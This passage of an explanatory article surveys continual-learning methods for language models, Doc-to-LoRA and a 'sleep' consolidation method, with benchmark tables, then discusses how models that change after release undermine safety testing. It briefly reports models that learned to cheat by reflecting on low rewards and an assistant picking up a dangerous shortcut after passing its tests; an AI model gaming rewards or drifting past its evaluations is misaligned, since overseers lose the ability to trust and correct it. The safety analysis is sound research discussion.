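Context distillation, like the self-distillation in the earlier experiments, uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a document and a question, the student's contains only the question, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. If the document is the company's guide to its private date format, the student learns to write the date correctly without the guide. Training on one question can teach the student only that answer, so researchers usually have a model generate many questions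 about the document.

All those questions make the method slow. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to predict the method's result. The original model reads the document once, and the hypernetwork turns that model's hidden states into a LoRA adapter. The hypernetwork learns from many documents to produce adapters that make the student answer like the teacher. Once trained, it can produce an adapter for a new document without gradient descent.

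On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with such an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the text in its prompt. The next table shows the results on 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from long documents. Scores are again relative to the model's score with the document in its prompt.

| Method | Relative score | Time to update |
|---|---|---|
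| Distillation on the actual test question | 90.1% | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 seconds |

The top row is an upper bound, because a real system doesn't know the question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary distillation with hundreds or thousands of questions would overtake Doc-to-LoRA, but it would take far longer.

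The adapters can also hold information from texts longer than the model's window. In an artificial test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. Its window holds about 8,000 tokens, but with Doc-to-LoRA it almost always recalled the number from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. The hypernetwork converts each section of a long text separately and combines the adapters. Its adapter for a textbook's second chapter therefore doesn't depend on the first chapter, so the method gives the model quick access to information but not the cumulative learning that Byrnes has in mind.

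*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning in sequence. Google Research announced the method to a wider audience in October in *The sleep framework*. The model's fast-updating blocks adapt to recent input, and its slower ones hold longer-term knowledge. Before new learning overwrites a fast block, the model enters a "sleep" phase in which it takes in no new data.

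The first stage, consolidation, adds a small set of new parameters to the next slower block. The model before the update acts as the teacher, and the updated model with the new parameters is the student. Training adjusts only the new parameters, so it doesn't overwrite older knowledge. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities and earns a reward for continuing the teacher's text in a similar way. The model then clears the temporary parameters in the fast block for reuse.

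In the second stage, also called "dreaming", the model writes its own training examples. It mixes in unrelated parts of the network to encourage new combinations, and keeps mainly the examples likely to change the weights most. A copy of the model trains on each one, and the model earns a reward if the copy then does better on a test. Anthropic has a different process of the same name.

Behrouz and colleagues tested consolidation on translation from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the model had not seen in training. When the model learned one after the other, ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains. With three levels of consolidation, the model translated almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Gains were smaller on mathematics. Qwen3-8B rose from 73.8% to 79.2% on the 2024 AIME problems, where GRPO reached 76.4%, but only from 68.1% to 69.0% on the 2025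 problems.

The full method also had to store facts from 200 passages and answer 974 questions without seeing the text.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 36.2% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that trains on self-written examples | 43.2% |
| Full sleep method | 46.2% |

Most of the gain came from dreaming. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that training works better when the data includes conclusions as well as the original sentences. The lead over SEAL is less certain, because each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

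All three methods rest on Byrnes's premise that lasting learning needs changes to the weights, but they also rest on the idea that a language model can turn its own experience into useful training, which he doubts. By his definition, a system that keeps distilling its context into its weights is a real continual learner, but he expects it to fail at building new concepts without outside help. The sleep results don't test that expectation, because people supplied the languages and facts. Dreaming also relies on a test of whether an example helped, and in a new field the model would have to invent the tests too.

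### Testing a model that changes after release

If weight changes are necessary, they create a problem for safety testing. Developers normally test a fixed version of a model, release it, and test again when they change it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that continual learning undermines this process, because the model keeps changing while people use it. A coding assistant could pass its tests and then learn a dangerous shortcut from one customer's code the next day. If every customer has a separate adapter, a developer with 10,000 customers has that many different models to test.

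In the talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Stephanie Chan argues that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that stays the same. An earlier version of the talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), gives reinforcement learning from feedback as an example. Developers use this training to make a model helpful and harmless before release, but later updates could weaken its effects just as they can erase other skills.

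The same risk applies to instructions moved out of the prompt. Charakorn and colleagues suggest distilling safety instructions into the weights so that the model does not have to process them every time. A developer can check that an instruction is still in the prompt, but once it is in the weights, they can tell whether a later update has damaged it only from the model's behaviour.

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because notes also change what an agent does. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiments, models with fixed weights reflected on their low rewards and learned to cheat as a result. People can at least read and delete notes, although a long memory may contain too many to check by hand. Separate adapters are also easy to remove, but people have to run new tests to find out how one has changed the model's behavior.

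Learning in context might also make weight updates safer. Chan has tested the hypothesis that it reduces forgetting, on the reasoning that if a model can infer its task from context, an update can be confined more closely to that task. If the coding assistant can identify a shortcut as specific to one customer's project, training on that project should have less effect on its work for everyone else.
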